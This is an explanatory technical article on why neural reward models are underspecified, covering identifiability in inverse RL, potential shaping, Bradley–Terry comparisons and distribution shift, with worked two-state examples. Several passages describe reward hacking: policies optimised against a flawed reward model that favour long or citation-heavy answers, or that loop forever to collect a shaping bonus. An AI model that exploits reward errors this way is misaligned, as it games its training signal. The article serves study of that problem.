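# Underspecification of neural reward models and generalization under distribution shift

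## How a reward is learned from data, and why the data may not settle it

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a number for how good that behaviour is. Developers train reward models because many goals are hard to write down. Nobody has an equation for a helpful answer or for considerate driving, but people can demonstrate the behaviour they want or pick the better of two attempts. One training procedure turns those demonstrations or choices into a reward model, and a second trains an AI system to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits the technique with much of ChatGPT's success.

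Many different networks can fit the same human judgments equally well but assign different rewards to inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely what can be inferred about a reward from demonstrations and comparisons, but mostly for rewards simple enough to write out as a table, and the implications for neural networks are much less clear.

### Rewards, policies and environments

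The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step in an environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ for the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for each such step, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and the return of that trajectory is

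$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

Lambert's toy example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the physics of the room determines the transitions. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One reasonable policy is to heat whenever the room is below 70. If temperatures come in whole degrees, the reward fits in a short table. This is a tabular reward, which has one free number for each state and action (or each transition) in a finite environment. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, whereas changing a neural network's output for one input usually changes its outputs for other inputs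 too.

Chatbot training simplifies this. The state is a prompt $x$ and the action is an entire response $y$. In the standard setup, the response does not determine the next prompt, so there are no transitions. The reward arrives once, for the full response, so there is no need for discounting. The reward to be learned is therefore a function $r(x, y)$.

### Working backwards to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives everyday cases: an economist infers what workers value from the job offers they accept, or an engineer extracts a reward from the flying of expert helicopter pilots. The log holds states, actions and next states but no rewards, so the learner needs an assumption connecting the two. A common one is the softmax rule

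$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for $a$ plus the discounted value of what follows. Better actions are more likely, but the expert sometimes slips.

The algorithm then fits the reward by maximum likelihood. It guesses a reward, computes the policy which that reward implies, and adjusts the guess until the expert's recorded actions are as probable as possible. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) show that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is equivalent to finding the most random policy whose average features match the expert's. A neural network can replace the weighted sum without any change to the likelihood, but they point out that the feature-matching justification no longer holds in that case, although the method appears to work well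 in practice.

Comparisons need a different assumption. A rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model says how often the rater picks each:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this logistic formula from a rater who perceives each reward plus independent random noise and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

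Training means choosing the network's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded choices likely. For a pair in which the rater chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. Scoring the chosen response 2 points higher costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and getting the pair backwards by 2 points costs 2.13.

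The network is usually a converted language model. A language model's last layer outputs one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, or about 128,000 scores for Meta's Llama 3. To make a reward model, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, developers take an instruction-tuned model and replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on the comparisons, often for only one pass to avoid overfitting. Nearly all of the network therefore comes from pretraining, and its internal features exist before training on the comparisons begins.

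### Three ways to end up with the wrong reward

Some errors in a reward model would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every answer to a cooking question. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the 5 points cancel and the loss stays the same. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write the general case as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Whether a good recipe deserves a higher score than good legal advice therefore can't be determined from such comparisons, however many there are. This doesn't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but it is a problem when taking the median score of several reward models, since each may have its own $C(x)$. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the loss to fix this. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the true reward of one reference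 response in advance would also solve the problem.

A reward is identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable when they determine it only up to a known set of changes. Rewards that cannot be distinguished using such data form an equivalence class.

Demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous than this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the word "degeneracy" for the large set of rewards under which one observed policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit a 1998 paper by Russell with the point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping, for example, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. But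 Gleave and Toyer warn that many of the remaining differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. For example, demonstrations from a driver who never skids don't show how to handle a skid. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define ambiguity as tolerable for a given application exactly when every reward compatible with the data yields the same output there.

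Estimation error comes from having too little data. Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.4 points, so that each rater prefers it about 60% of the time. With three raters, the majority will pick the worse answer about 35% of the time. With 101 raters, that figure drops to around 2%. More data fixes this kind of error, but developers can't buy unlimited amounts. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. The fix also works only if raters choose according to the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly, and if they fail, extra data will bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

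Several functions may still fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same distribution as the training data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. This is a problem when the predictors behave differently on other inputs, because the pipeline returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Which one it returns can depend on only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

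*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, which are never more than 0.01 apart on the interval from −π to π. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Training examples from inside the interval give a network almost no reason to follow one curve rather than the other outside it.

Suppose that in nearly every pair used to train a reward model, the preferred answer is both accurate and full of citations. One network might learn to score accuracy, while another learns to score citations, a spurious feature that accompanies the preferred answers but isn't why people prefer them. Both would do well on held-out pairs, but the second would give a false answer with citations a high score and the first would give it a low one.

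Underspecification concerns which reward model a real training run returns, and this can remain unsettled even when unlimited data would identify the reward. If every pair follows the pattern, no number of such pairs will separate accuracy from citations, so the reward is only partially identifiable. But suppose one pair in 10,000 breaks the pattern. Unlimited data would then rule out the citation-scoring network, so in the formal sense the data distinguish the two rewards. That network would still lose only a hundredth of a percentage point of held-out accuracy, and no developer would reject it for that.

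D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the label in the training set, so the best predictor for that set would use it, and every retrained copy should have the same defect. With underspecification, by contrast, retrained copies differ from one another. Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in reward models that differed only in their seeds.

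### Inputs unlike the training data

The support of a training distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs a model trained on and the distribution it receives in use. A shift inside the support changes only how often each input appears, while other shifts introduce inputs from outside it. A shift inside the support would not harm a reward model that was exactly right on every input there, but real reward models are right only on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that high held-out accuracy can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. A shift can make that subgroup most of what the model receives. Outside the support, the training examples provide no direct evidence of the right score.

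The simplest shift is in the prompts or other inputs. For example, people might train a reward model on comparisons of everyday chat and then use it to score medical advice or computer code.

A change in the environment's dynamics can make different transitions possible even if the task stays the same. If the thermostat moves to a house with a furnace so strong that the room jumps from 65 to 80 degrees in one step, the old data contain no evidence about what that step is worth, because it never occurred in the old house. The same problem arises when engineers learn a reward in simulation and use it on a physical robot. Skalse and colleagues state that if the two environments have very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward in the new environment depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to select one function over others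 that fit the data equally well. Single-turn chatbot training avoids this kind of shift because it has no transitions.

It does not avoid policy-induced shift, which comes from optimising a policy against the reward model itself. RLHF typically maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Raters judged responses from some earlier distribution. As training proceeds the policy's responses change, and the reward model has to score lengths, styles and formats that were rare or absent in the comparisons, even if the prompts are the same as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution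 and how well it does so on the optimised policy's.

This shift is also systematic, because optimisation makes high-scoring responses more probable, including those that score highly by mistake. New prompts trigger the reward model's errors only by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues call the dynamic under optimisation "semi-adversarial". A held-out test would almost never reveal an error that affects one response in a million, but a strong enough optimiser could still make that error common.

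The existing theorems from Skalse and colleagues assume finite sets of states and actions, allow any assignment of numbers to transitions, and assume unlimited data. In that setting, one can list the transitions that the data never cover, because their entries in the reward table are blank. A neural network, however, outputs a reward even for inputs far from its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how this happens in networks built from linear pieces. Training creates no new pieces beyond the edge of the data, so the outermost ones extend indefinitely, and the network keeps producing confident-looking numbers from a formula fitted elsewhere. Those numbers could be sensible, since networks generalise by sharing weights between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They could also come from the citation-scoring rule, applied where it is badly wrong.

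The central question is whether a theorem about tabular rewards guarantees anything about a neural reward model on inputs outside its training data. The answer depends on whether there are rewards that a table would allow but the network cannot represent, and on which of the remaining rewards training produces.

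## What unlimited data determine when the reward is a table

An example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions. Staying leaves the agent where it is, and going moves it to the other state. The reward is a table with four entries, $-1$ for going from A and 0 for everything else. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Unlimited expert demonstrations in this environment would not be enough to determine the reward table. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data would reveal about the reward in any finite environment, both for demonstrations and for several kinds of comparison.

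### Which rewards produce the same data

A kind of data can be treated as a function $f$ that maps a reward to data. For demonstrations, $f(R)$ is the policy of an expert whose reward is $R$. For comparisons, $f(R)$ gives the probability that a rater prefers one item to another, for every pair of items. Two rewards are in the same equivalence class if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a learning algorithm will learn a reward in the true reward's class, but the data don't determine which member of the class is the true reward.

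Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what we want to compute from the reward. Call that $g(R)$; it could be an optimal policy, for example. The ambiguity is tolerable, in the sense defined earlier, if $g$ takes a single value throughout each class. Suppose the data fix the reward only up to multiplication by a positive number. We can still find the best policy, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but we can't tell whether that policy is worth its running costs, because that depends on the scale of the reward.

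Ambiguity in an intermediate quantity also carries over to anything computed from it. For example, if two rewards have identical Q-values, no algorithm that uses only the Q-values can distinguish them.

### Potential shaping

Engineers often add bonus rewards to guide an agent during training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer was to give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, these additions come to

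$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Other bonuses can go wrong. For example, an agent that earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplying by a positive number may alter the optimal policy.

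In the two-state environment, let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$. The entry for going from A to B becomes $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 8$, and the other entries follow in the same way.

| | True reward | Shaped reward | Advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Go from B | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The two rewards look like different tasks, since one has a small penalty for leaving A and the other has a large bonus for it. The last column gives the advantage of each action, which is its value minus the value of the best action in that state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

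Under the true reward, both states have value 0, because the agent can stay put and receive 0 at every step. Going from A to B therefore has an advantage of −1, and the other three actions have an advantage of 0. Under the shaped reward, staying in B forever gives −1 at every step, for a discounted total of $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$. Leaving B gives −10 immediately and leads to A, where the agent can stay and receive 0. Both actions in B therefore have value −10 and advantage 0. Going from A to B gives 8 immediately but leads to a state with value −10, for a total of $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$, compared with 0 for staying. All four advantages are therefore the same under both rewards.

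### What demonstrations determine

Skalse and colleagues analyse two versions of the soft-optimal expert, which follows the softmax rule. A Boltzmann-rational expert applies the softmax to ordinary optimal Q-values, while a maximum-causal-entropy expert also values randomness in its own future actions. Either expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over successor states.

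The argument for shaping is short. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the softmax probabilities. With the noise set to the scale of the softmax formula above, the policy gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b),$$

so it determines the gaps between actions in each state but not the overall level. An observer can pick any level for each state and then work back to a reward that produces those Q-values. For the maximum-causal-entropy expert, raising the level by $B(s)$ changes the expected immediate reward by $B(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[B(s')]$, which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -B$. Economists reached this result first, for models of people choosing between options over time. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

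If the reward depends only on the state and action, demonstrations therefore leave one number per state undetermined. The two-state table has four entries, so demonstrations determine only two of its four dimensions. A Boltzmann-rational expert would go from A about 27% of the time under either reward in the table. Knowing in advance the reward for staying in each state would rule out the shaped reward.

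Redistribution matters when the reward also depends on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state X or Y with equal probability. The reward might be 0 in both cases, or 5 for reaching X and −5 for reaching Y. The average is the same, so the expert behaves the same way. In general, redistribution can change individual rewards in any way that preserves each action's average immediate reward, $\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$, in every state. This allows any change to the rewards for impossible transitions, which have probability zero. An observer who sees only the expert's trajectories also learns nothing about the rewards for transitions out of unreachable states.

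The remaining ambiguity in the reward doesn't matter if the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A soft-optimal expert's behavior therefore determines the whole ranking of policies, which is useful because reinforcement learning often doesn't find the best policy.

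An expert who never makes a mistake reveals much less. The original theorem from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* covers rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

for every action $a$, where $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under always taking $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the policy. The condition is thus that the policy's own action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that $a$ leads to. These are inequalities, so each one rules out a range of rewards without pinning down a number.

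A reward of zero everywhere always fits the data, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from two others: the units of reward are arbitrary, and the observed behaviour may be optimal under rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They show that observing the agent in further environments can reduce the last ambiguity. Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin, but the data do not support this rule for choosing.

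Skalse and colleagues exclude the all-zero reward in most cases by assuming that the expert sometimes takes each optimal action, so any action it never takes must be worse. Many rewards still remain, because one can assign any value to each state and make each suboptimal action worse by any positive amount. In the two-state environment, the optimal expert never goes from A, whether going is worse by 0.01 or 1,000. If the expert also starts in A, it never visits B, so the rewards there can be almost anything as long as they don't make going to B worthwhile.

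Such data are enough to reproduce an optimal policy, but generally not to determine which of two imperfect policies is better. Skalse and Abate show that this ranking is ambiguous in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

### What comparisons determine

Now suppose that raters compare fragments of behaviour, which can start in any possible state and have any length. The chance that a rater prefers one fragment follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the return of each fragment as its reward. An empty fragment has a return of zero. If a rater prefers a single transition to an empty fragment with probability $P$, then

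$$R(s,a,s') = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

This determines the reward of every transition that can occur, so only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. In the two-state environment, raters would choose leaving A over doing nothing about 27% of the time under the true reward and 99.97% of the time under the shaped one.

This is the strongest positive result in the paper, but it needs raters to compare one step of behaviour with nothing, and nobody collects such data. It also requires raters to add up only the rewards inside the fragment. Shaping changes the return of an $n$-step fragment by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, so a rater who gives credit for leaving the agent better placed than it was at the start may be judging by a shaped reward. In that case, an algorithm that doesn't allow for this will learn the shaped reward table.

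Comparisons of full trajectories reveal less. Shaping changes a full trajectory's return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. If all possible starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot rule out this kind of shaping or determine the rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches. In the two-state environment, they cannot rule out the shaped table if every trajectory starts in A. They can if some start in B, because shaping lowers the returns of those trajectories by 10 points relative to those that start in A.

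In chatbot training, each prompt is a starting state and no comparison links one prompt to another, so each prompt has its own constant $C(x)$.

These results depend on raters making mistakes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 10. A perfectly consistent rater always ranks them in that order, but would give the same answers if they were worth 1, 9 and 10. A noisy rater would prefer the middle outcome to the lowest in 73% of comparisons in the first case and 99.97% in the second. Because the error rate depends on the size of the gap between two values, the gap can be estimated from the error rate with enough repeated comparisons.

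The difference can change the optimal policy. Suppose one action always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the lowest or the highest with equal probability, for an average value of 5.5. The second action is better if the middle outcome is worth 2 and worse if it is worth 9.

Other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of the gaps. A rater who gets 10% of all pairs wrong, whatever the gap, reveals only the order. A majority vote over a very large number of raters also reveals only the order, because it removes the noise and with it the information about the gaps.

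Noiseless comparisons of sequences can recover the missing information in some environments but not in others. Skalse and colleagues give an environment with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another of their examples, only one transition has a nonzero reward, and any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons.

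| Unlimited data | What remains free | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; unreachable transitions | Yes |
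| Noiseless comparisons of all fragments | Impossible transitions; at least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order and the zero point | Not always |

### When the environment changes

Suppose going from A stops working, so that each attempt leaves the agent in A and still gives a reward of $-1$. A policy of always trying to go is now worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, the worst possible result from A. Under the shaped table, each attempt gives a reward of 8, so the same policy is worth 80, and an agent that maximised the shaped reward would keep trying forever.

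The 8 was an advance payment for arriving in B, where the shaped reward takes the money back. The agent now collects the payment without ever arriving. More generally, let the dynamics change from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. Apart from harmless shaping in the new environment, the error in the entry for a state and action is

$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[\Phi(S')] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[\Phi(S')]\big).$$

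Here it is $0.9 \times (10 - 0) = 9$, which turns a reward of −1 into 8.

The shaped table can favor the wrong action even when going from A fails only some of the time. If going fails with probability $p$, the error is $9p$, so the table favors going once $p$ exceeds 1/9. The demonstrations fit any potential equally well, and with $\Phi(B) = 1{,}000$ the threshold falls to 1/900. However small the change, some reward in the class favors the wrong action.

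Giving each transition its own entry, so that moving from A to B is separate from staying in A, would not fix this. The shaping formula would then correctly give −1 for a failed attempt, but attempts never failed in the original environment. The data therefore don't constrain that entry, and a learning algorithm could put any number in it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem can be just as bad when the new environment contains no new transitions. For example, the action that leads to X or Y with equal probability is really worth 0, and a reward of $c$ for X and $-c$ for Y fits the demonstrations for any $c$. If the probability of X rises to 60%, the action's expected reward becomes $0.6c - 0.4c = 0.2c$. The action then looks worth 100 if $c = 500$ and −100 if $c = -500$.

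Their transfer theorem generalises this. For any choice of target numbers $L(s,a)$, some reward in the true reward's class has an expected value of exactly $L(s,a)$ in the new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. For each such state and action, the rewards for the successor states must satisfy two linear equations. Their average under the old probabilities must stay the same, and their average under the new ones must equal $L(s,a)$. These equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions both sum to 1 and so are never multiples of each other.

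The theorem applies to any data computable from Q-values, including the behaviour of optimal and soft-optimal experts. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, which reveal the reward of each possible transition separately. A reward learned from these comparisons would transfer to new dynamics as long as every transition in the new environment was possible in the old one.

Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They show that after any change in the dynamics, however slight, every class of rewards that such data cannot distinguish contains rewards whose distance from each other is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for a change in the discount if the data allow shaping and the agent's actions affect what happens next. In the two-state environment,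 lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.88 makes going from A optimal under the shaped table, because the later penalties in B no longer cancel the bonus of 8.

The transfer theorem needs rewards that can depend on the successor state. If they depend only on the state and action, redistribution disappears, and an algorithm cannot assign $c$ to X and $-c$ to Y. Soft-optimal demonstrations then leave one free number per state. The learned reward can still be badly wrong after a change, as it was when going from A stopped working, but its errors must all come from a single potential and can't take arbitrary values everywhere. Cao and colleagues work with such rewards and show that a second discount or a sufficiently different environment can remove much of the remaining freedom. But if the demonstrator does care about where an action leads, assuming that the reward depends only on the state and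 action just hides the ambiguity.

### What the theorems assume

The learning algorithm needs a correct model of the demonstrator or rater. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when an algorithm wrongly assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert. It still ranks policies correctly only if the mistake is about how noisy the expert is, since this just rescales the reward. It can identify the optimal policies under a weaker condition, as long as the expert gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. An algorithm that assumes a perfectly optimal expert doesn't tolerate such errors. There is also no guarantee if the algorithm assumes the wrong dynamics or discounting. Wrong discounting is a realistic worry, because psychologists have found that a hyperbolic curve fits people's discounting better than the exponential one that most algorithms assume.

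The results on comparisons depend heavily on unlimited data. A reward is easy to infer from a preference probability of 27%, but much harder from one near 0 or 1. A transition worth 8 loses to an empty fragment about once in 3,000 comparisons, and one worth 10 loses about once in 22,000. Telling them apart by comparing each with the empty fragment would take tens of thousands of judgments for a single entry in the table, although comparing the two transitions with each other would take far fewer.

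A nearly exact fit also isn't always good enough. Suppose going from A is worth −0.001 under one reward and 0.001 under another. A Boltzmann-rational expert would go from A about half the time under either reward, and the two rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. If shaping doesn't change the expert's behaviour in the model, ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them large.

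For shaping, the restriction to finite sets of states and actions is partly a convenience, since Kang's version of the result allows a continuous range of states. The potential in that version can still be any bounded function of the state, apart from a technical condition, so its values at nearby states can be completely different.

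## What changes when the reward is a neural network

The theorems about reward tables assume that each entry can take any value, that data is unlimited and that the fit is perfect. A neural reward model has a fixed number of weights, trains on limited data and never fits that data exactly.

### Inside the training data

Representing the reward as a neural network does not change which reward functions unlimited data can distinguish. A network that fits the data perfectly therefore computes some member of the true reward's equivalence class, at least on the support of the data distribution.

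The architecture can rule out some of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. In the two-state environment, a network that takes only the current state as input can't represent the shaped reward, which is −1 for staying in B and −10 for leaving it. But it can't represent the true reward either, because that also depends on the action, and no reward it can represent would fit the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that existing methods return a unique reward only by adding restrictions like this one, often implicitly. For example, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning needs strong conditions, such as rewards that depend only on the state and deterministic transitions.

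Making the network bigger brings the ambiguity back. A large enough network can reproduce any finite table, so the transfer theorem still applies. We can choose any expected reward for each action whose transition probabilities have changed, and some setting of the weights will produce those rewards while fitting the demonstrations perfectly. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would reach those weights.

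### Outside the training data

A table would have no entry for an input missing from the training data, but a neural network still scores it by extending the formula it fitted to other inputs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It shows that outside the range of the training data, the network's output quickly becomes a straight line along any direction from the origin. Suppose such a network scores answers by length alone, no training answer exceeds 500 words, and the score rises by 1 point per 250 words near that limit. If the line continues, a 5,000-word answer will score 18 points higher than a 500-word one, and the Bradley–Terry model will treat a preference for the longer answer as practically certain.

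The straight line is sometimes correct, because *Exactness at Inference* points out that these networks learn linear functions everywhere if the training inputs are diverse enough. The paper also warns against relying on intuition to extend the result to other networks. In its measurements, a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a GELU unit, a smoother alternative to ReLU, flattens out on one side. Reward models built from language models are much more complicated than either network, and the two-layer theorem does not cover them.

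An input can be close to the training data and still be outside its support. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), small ReLU networks trained on inputs of 0 and 1 all predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently in between. The networks varied more from seed to seed when the training data contained no noise. The paper adds that a built-in symmetry can extend the support. For example, an architecture that ignores shifts of its input will treat a shifted training example like the original.

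### Recovering a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can still yield a specific reward if the learner adds an assumption, called a normalisation, that picks one reward from the class. A common normalisation is to treat the reward of one action, called the anchor action, as known in every state. For example, an economist might set the reward for doing nothing to zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* builds an algorithm called GenPQR on this idea, assuming a maximum-causal-entropy expert. Its starting point is that the logarithm of the expert's policy is itself a reward that fits the demonstrations. Applying the softmax to log-probabilities just returns the original probabilities. GenPQR then converts this reward into the one that satisfies the normalisation. With an anchor action $a^\dagger$ worth zero, the conversion is

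$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a^\dagger)\big], \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^\dagger).$$

In the two-state environment, a maximum-causal-entropy expert goes about 36% of the time from A and about 39% from B. We take staying as the anchor action.

| | True reward | Log-probability | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Go from A | −1 | −1.01 | −1 |
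| Stay in B | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Go from B | 0 | −0.93 | 0 |

We recover the second row by treating the log-probabilities as rewards. Staying in A forever is worth $-0.45/0.1 = -4.50$, and staying in B forever is worth $-4.99$ (using the unrounded log-probability). Going from A to B and then staying there is worth $-1.01 + 0.9 \times (-4.99) = -5.50$. This is 1 less than staying in A, so the recovered reward for going is $-1$.

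In a large environment, the first step is an ordinary classification problem: predict the expert's action from the state. The second is a series of regressions that estimate $Q$. Either step can use a neural network, and the paper bounds the resulting error. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a typical case is

$$\|\hat r - r\| \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}\, C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{n}}\right).$$

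Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, $d_Q$ and $d_\pi$ measure the flexibility of the two networks, and $p$ is a lower bound on the probability of any action. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains because the $Q$ network can't represent its targets exactly. The two $C$ factors are large when the expert's data rarely cover what the anchor policy would do. If the expert takes the anchor action only 1% of the time in some state, $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is at least 100. $C_{\text{cov}}$ includes the same factor, so the bound grows at least 100-fold. A discount of 0.9 multiplies the bound by another factor of 10.

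The norm on the left is the root-mean-square error over the states and actions in the expert's data. The theorem extends reward recovery to neural networks with finite data, but it bounds only this average error. A network could satisfy the bound and still be very wrong about a state the expert never visits.

The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates part of the solution from anchor-action data alone. With 200 simulated trajectories and a rarely used anchor, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. The anchor action's true reward was zero in every simulation, so the results show how well the methods estimate a reward when the normalisation is correct, which is the part of the problem that more data can help with.

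### What an anchor cannot establish

If the expert's true reward were the shaped table, with −1 for staying in B, the demonstrations would be identical. GenPQR would therefore recover the same rewards as before, and they would be wrong. More demonstrations would only make its estimate of the wrong table more precise.

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives economists a version of the test for tolerable ambiguity. If a quantity varies within an equivalence class, its value comes from the normalisation rather than the data. Gao compares this to reporting a temperature change as a percentage. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a 1,000% increase in Celsius but a 3.6% increase in kelvins.

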